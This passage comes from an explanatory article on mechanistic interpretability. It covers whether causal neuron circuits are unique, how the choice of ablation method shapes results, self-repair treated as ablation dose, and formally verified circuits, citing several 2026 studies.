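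*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is an unusually complete test because it measures all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons. Each question required two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' outputs with their outputs on a question about the first step alone. Replacing all 12 made the model favor the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

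A few of the 12 neurons were usually enough to change the answer. For the question about *The Lion King*, the smallest sufficient groups had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

But the neurons hardly interacted. After rescaling, the sum of their individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold for a notable effect.

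Both results can hold in a simple additive game. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1, and the answer changes once the preference has fallen by 4. Any four neurons are enough, so there are 495 smallest groups, many of which have no neuron in common. Yet twelve equal scores describe the game exactly. There are many smallest groups because of the threshold, not because the neurons can replace one another as the two temperature columns can.

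This would also explain why Yavuz found separate sufficient groups in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of 13 where it was more confident. If changing the answer took seven of the twelve neurons in the additive game, any two sufficient groups would overlap. Yavuz warns that the cutoff between the two confidence levels was chosen after looking at some of the results.

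*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses a similar idea to prove that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. A large network has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same total signal. If the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives, these small differences don't change the answer.

Finding two separate circuits therefore doesn't determine whether to report sets or scores. As with input features, that depends on how much each group's value differs from the sum of its members' scores. After rescaling, the difference is small for most subsets of the 12 neurons but large for the name movers and their backups.

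### Different ways to ablate a component

The choice of v matters for internal components just as it does for inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several ways to ablate a component: adding noise to the input, or replacing the component's output with zero, its average, its output for another input, or the constant that harms the model least.

Yavuz found a case where the result depended almost entirely on this choice. In a model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and the group had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing their outputs with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the outputs were nearly the same for every question. The individual scores were accurate for the game with zeros, yet there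 was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular capital. The group's coalition value in that game would have been just as misleading as the individual scores.

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87% also depends on how everything outside the circuit is ablated. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the circuit generally scored lower when the ablated outputs were replaced with outputs from other sentences than when they were replaced with averages. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

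Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the usual methods differ in how much of a component's signal they remove. They studied models judging whether statements were true or false. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron's signal intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its output for the opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of a later component approximately follows

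contribution = own effect + γ × dose

where γ is constant for each later component. If γ is negative, the component works against the neuron's signal, and its opposition shrinks as the signal gets weaker. What looks like self-repair is then an effect that was already present in the intact network. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a clear nonzero γ, and it was negative for 52 of them. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. This explanation doesn't cover every case, but it suggests that "present" and "absent" are only two points on a scale, and that different ablations can measure the same group at different points.

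Researchers disagree about whether the resulting circuits are equivalent. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task and found that the circuits had different components but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. Both results can be correct because changing the inputs and changing the analysis are different tests.

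### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce the dependence on particular inputs and replacement values by using software to prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. A circuit qualifies if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output throughout that range. They can also require this for every replacement value that the ablated components could produce on inputs from a chosen range.

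In tests on small image classifiers, circuits found by checking individual inputs stayed within the tolerance over the whole range in only 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the replacement values were varied instead, circuits found with zeros or averages stayed within it in 33% to 63% of cases. The proven circuits always did, by construction, and were of similar size, but they took far longer to find. For handwritten digits, finding a circuit with guaranteed behaviour over a range of inputs took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

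A circuit that is guaranteed to be faithful isn't necessarily as small as possible. Adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, for example if they push the output away from the correct answer. Suppose that component 1 gives the correct output and that components 2 and 3 cancel each other out. Removing only 2 or only 3 breaks the circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps all three, even though component 1 is enough by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that if the allowed replacement values cover the range of inputs and can be combined freely, enlarging a faithful circuit never breaks it, so this problem can't arise.

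Under this condition, importance by removal can help to find the smallest circuit. A set is *blocking* if the network can't reproduce the behaviour without it. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. In the kiosk example, the holiday alone forms one blocking set, and the two temperature columns together form another. The smallest sufficient sets therefore consist of the holiday and one temperature column. Hadad and colleagues collect small blocking sets and look for the smallest set that contains a member of each.

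This search can still take exponentially long in the worst case. A weaker goal is to find a circuit with at least one component that it can't lose. Hadad and colleagues credit Adolfi and two co-authors with a binary search that finds one in roughly ten checks for a thousand components. Making sure that no single component can be dropped may take on the order of a million checks. Each check requires a proof about the network, which current software can't provide for the largest models.
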